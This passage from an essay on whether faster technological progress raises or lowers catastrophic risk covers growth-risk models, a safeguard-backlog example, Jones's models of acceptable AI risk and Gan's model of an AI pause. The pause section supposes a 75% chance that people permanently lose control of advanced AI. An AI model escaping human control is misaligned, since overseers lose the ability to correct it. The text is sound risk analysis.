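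Stopping progress altogether would be worse. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. But faster progress helps only if technology eventually becomes very safe, because otherwise catastrophe is certain in the end at any speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that growing wealth could reduce the risk from technology. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. In the model, the risk δ is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. At first they keep everything, and risk rises with technology. Later they give up enough consumption that risk falls, even though technology is still becoming more dangerous. Long-term survival is possible only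 if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer.

In their example, the risk is 0.1% a year now and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-time risk of about 1.1% from the jump itself would cancel this gain. They chose some of the numbers for clarity, so the 65% is not a forecast.

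Trammell and Aschenbrenner model yearly transition risk as proportional to speed^ζ. Without any safety policy, the total risk from a given set of inventions is then proportional to speed^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Effect of running experiments at the same time | Change in X if speed doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Together they are less dangerous | 29% lower |
| 1 | None: each has its own fixed risk | None |
| 1.5 | Together they are more dangerous | 41% higher |

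A good safety policy makes it more likely that faster technology will lower total risk, but this result depends partly on one safety measure covering many experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses can do that, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. However, according to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth can become more dangerous beyond some limit if each increase in the pace of experiments adds more risk than the last.

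The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an earlier draft, arguing that fear of rivals can lead countries to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed timetable while technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero.

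### When safeguards fall behind

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose people will make 100 dangerous inventions, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe until its safeguard exists. One invention arrives at the start of each year and its safeguard arrives at the end, so there are 100 unprotected years in total. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

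If inventions and safeguards both arrive ten times as fast, each invention is unprotected for a tenth of a year. The total falls to 10 unprotected years, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 − 0.999^10, or 1.0%.

If only inventions speed up, all 100 arrive within ten years, but their safeguards still take a century. Invention n arrives after (n − 1)/10 years and its safeguard after n years, so the last invention is unprotected for 90.1 years. The unprotected periods of all 100 inventions add up to 4,555 years, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^4555, or 99%.

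The next table keeps inventions at ten times their original speed and varies the speed of safeguards:

| Speed of safeguards, compared with the original | Total unprotected years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 4,555 | 99% |
| 2 times | 2,030 | 87% |
| 5 times | 515 | 40% |
| 8.5 times | 99 | 9.4% |
| 10 times | 10 | 1.0% |

Safeguards have to become about 8.5 times as fast to keep the risk at its original level. If they become only five times as fast, the risk rises to about four times that level.

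In practice, some safeguards would be hard to deploy fast enough. Even in the Covid-19 emergency, a new vaccine took most of a year to test, make and approve, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for a regulator. Replacing vulnerable cryptography takes years, though software repairs can be much faster.

The example probably exaggerates the danger because nobody in it reacts. After ten years there are 90 unprotected inventions and a risk of almost 9% a year. Governments that noticed would probably restrict some of the inventions or spend much more on safeguards.

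### How much risk growth is worth

Even if AI adds to the risk of extinction, people might accept some of that risk for higher living standards or longer lives. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much they should accept. In the simplest model, using AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. People should continue as long as

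v(c) < g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and people should use AI until v rises to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and they should stop immediately because v is already higher than that.

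How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level, which takes 40 years. The total risk of extinction is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%.

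In a second model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, the benefit people get from consumption has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because people gain years of life, which is also what they lose in a catastrophe.

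The results depend heavily on γ, and Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are made up. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, for instance because it prevents all future generations, should accept less risk than the table suggests. People would disagree about the gamble, since the poor have more to gain from growth than the rich. The models also assume that society faces no risk of extinction if it rejects AI. If AI could also remove some existing danger, it would be worth a larger risk.

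### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Bostrom recommends differential technological development, or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would avoid research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This approach can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions affects the risk. In the backlog example, an invention adds no risk if its safeguard is ready beforehand.

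Broad safeguards are especially useful. If inventions in the backlog example arrived ten times as fast but each yearly safeguard covered that year's ten inventions, the chance of catastrophe would be about 5% instead of 99%.

There is also an economic case for spending much more on protection. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. One percent of US GDP in 2020 was about $210 billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million that year specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending.

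A common objection to this approach is that people can't tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. The same protein design tools can help find medicines or disguise toxins, and Wittmann and colleagues needed them to find the gap in DNA screening. Prediction is even harder because a harmless technology can become dangerous when somebody combines it with a later one. Bostrom also warns that the approach will not be enough where attack has a lasting advantage over defence. The approach is therefore most useful for clearly protective work, such as DNA screening. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that society can move effort towards safety without trying to slow science as a whole.

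### Slowing down

Bostrom considers a complete halt to invention unrealistic, and so costly that it would be an existential catastrophe in itself. A temporary slowdown in one technology is more practical. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models one for AI:

monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S)

Step risk is Gan's term for the transition risk of each advance in capability. Slowing down adds months of state risk, while the total step risk stays the same unless S, the stock of safety knowledge, grows. A slowdown therefore reduces total risk only if people learn enough about safety in the meantime.

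Gan's scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms the top experts at nearly every mental task. The chance that people permanently lose control during that time is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.018, because the early AI is not yet very dangerous, but safety research during the pause cuts the later risk to 0.493. The total is 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

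In a stricter plan, a company does only safety research for the first year. It then develops AI at the original pace, using a smaller share of its growing computing power and devoting the rest to safety. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in the main scenario. The company's customers would receive no service for 30 months.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. Gan chose a value for it that reproduces the AI Futures Project's own estimate of 40%, so these figures are not independent evidence that a pause would work. If the true productivity were below 57% of that value, no plan in the model could stay within both Gan's limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. The 75% is also disputed, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%.

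Delay is limited because a rival could catch up in about a year. A company or country that paused for longer might lose its lead to a less careful competitor, so longer pauses would probably require an agreement between the competitors.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, says the mental work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold each year. According to a forum post introducing the paper, once AI could do much of the work of human researchers, progress would be this fast even if computing power stopped growing and AI did not improve itself.

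Almost 12 years passed between Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction and the first nuclear test, and another four before the Soviet Union had a bomb. If technology had advanced ten times faster, these periods would have been about 14 months and five months. Diplomats would still have needed time to negotiate treaties, and parliaments to approve them.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-supported dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. They argue that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI, so some preparation has to start now.

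A Princeton (2026) summary of Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which might give people time to deal with AI's risks. But a single field can speed up long before the whole economy does, as mathematics did in 2026, the year AI also found the weaknesses in cryptography. Slow growth elsewhere does not delay dangers of this kind, and it may delay safeguards that need factories, trials or new equipment.

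Another objection is that AI will speed up safeguards too. It can find and repair software flaws, design vaccines and help officials analyse new rules. If AI sped everything up equally, a faster century could be safer than a slow one, on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. But some steps are hard to shorten. A vaccine trial has to last long enough to reveal side effects, and voters need time to understand a proposal and object to it. Governments could skip these steps to keep up, but tightly coupled systems would then have more accidents and people would have less influence over the result.
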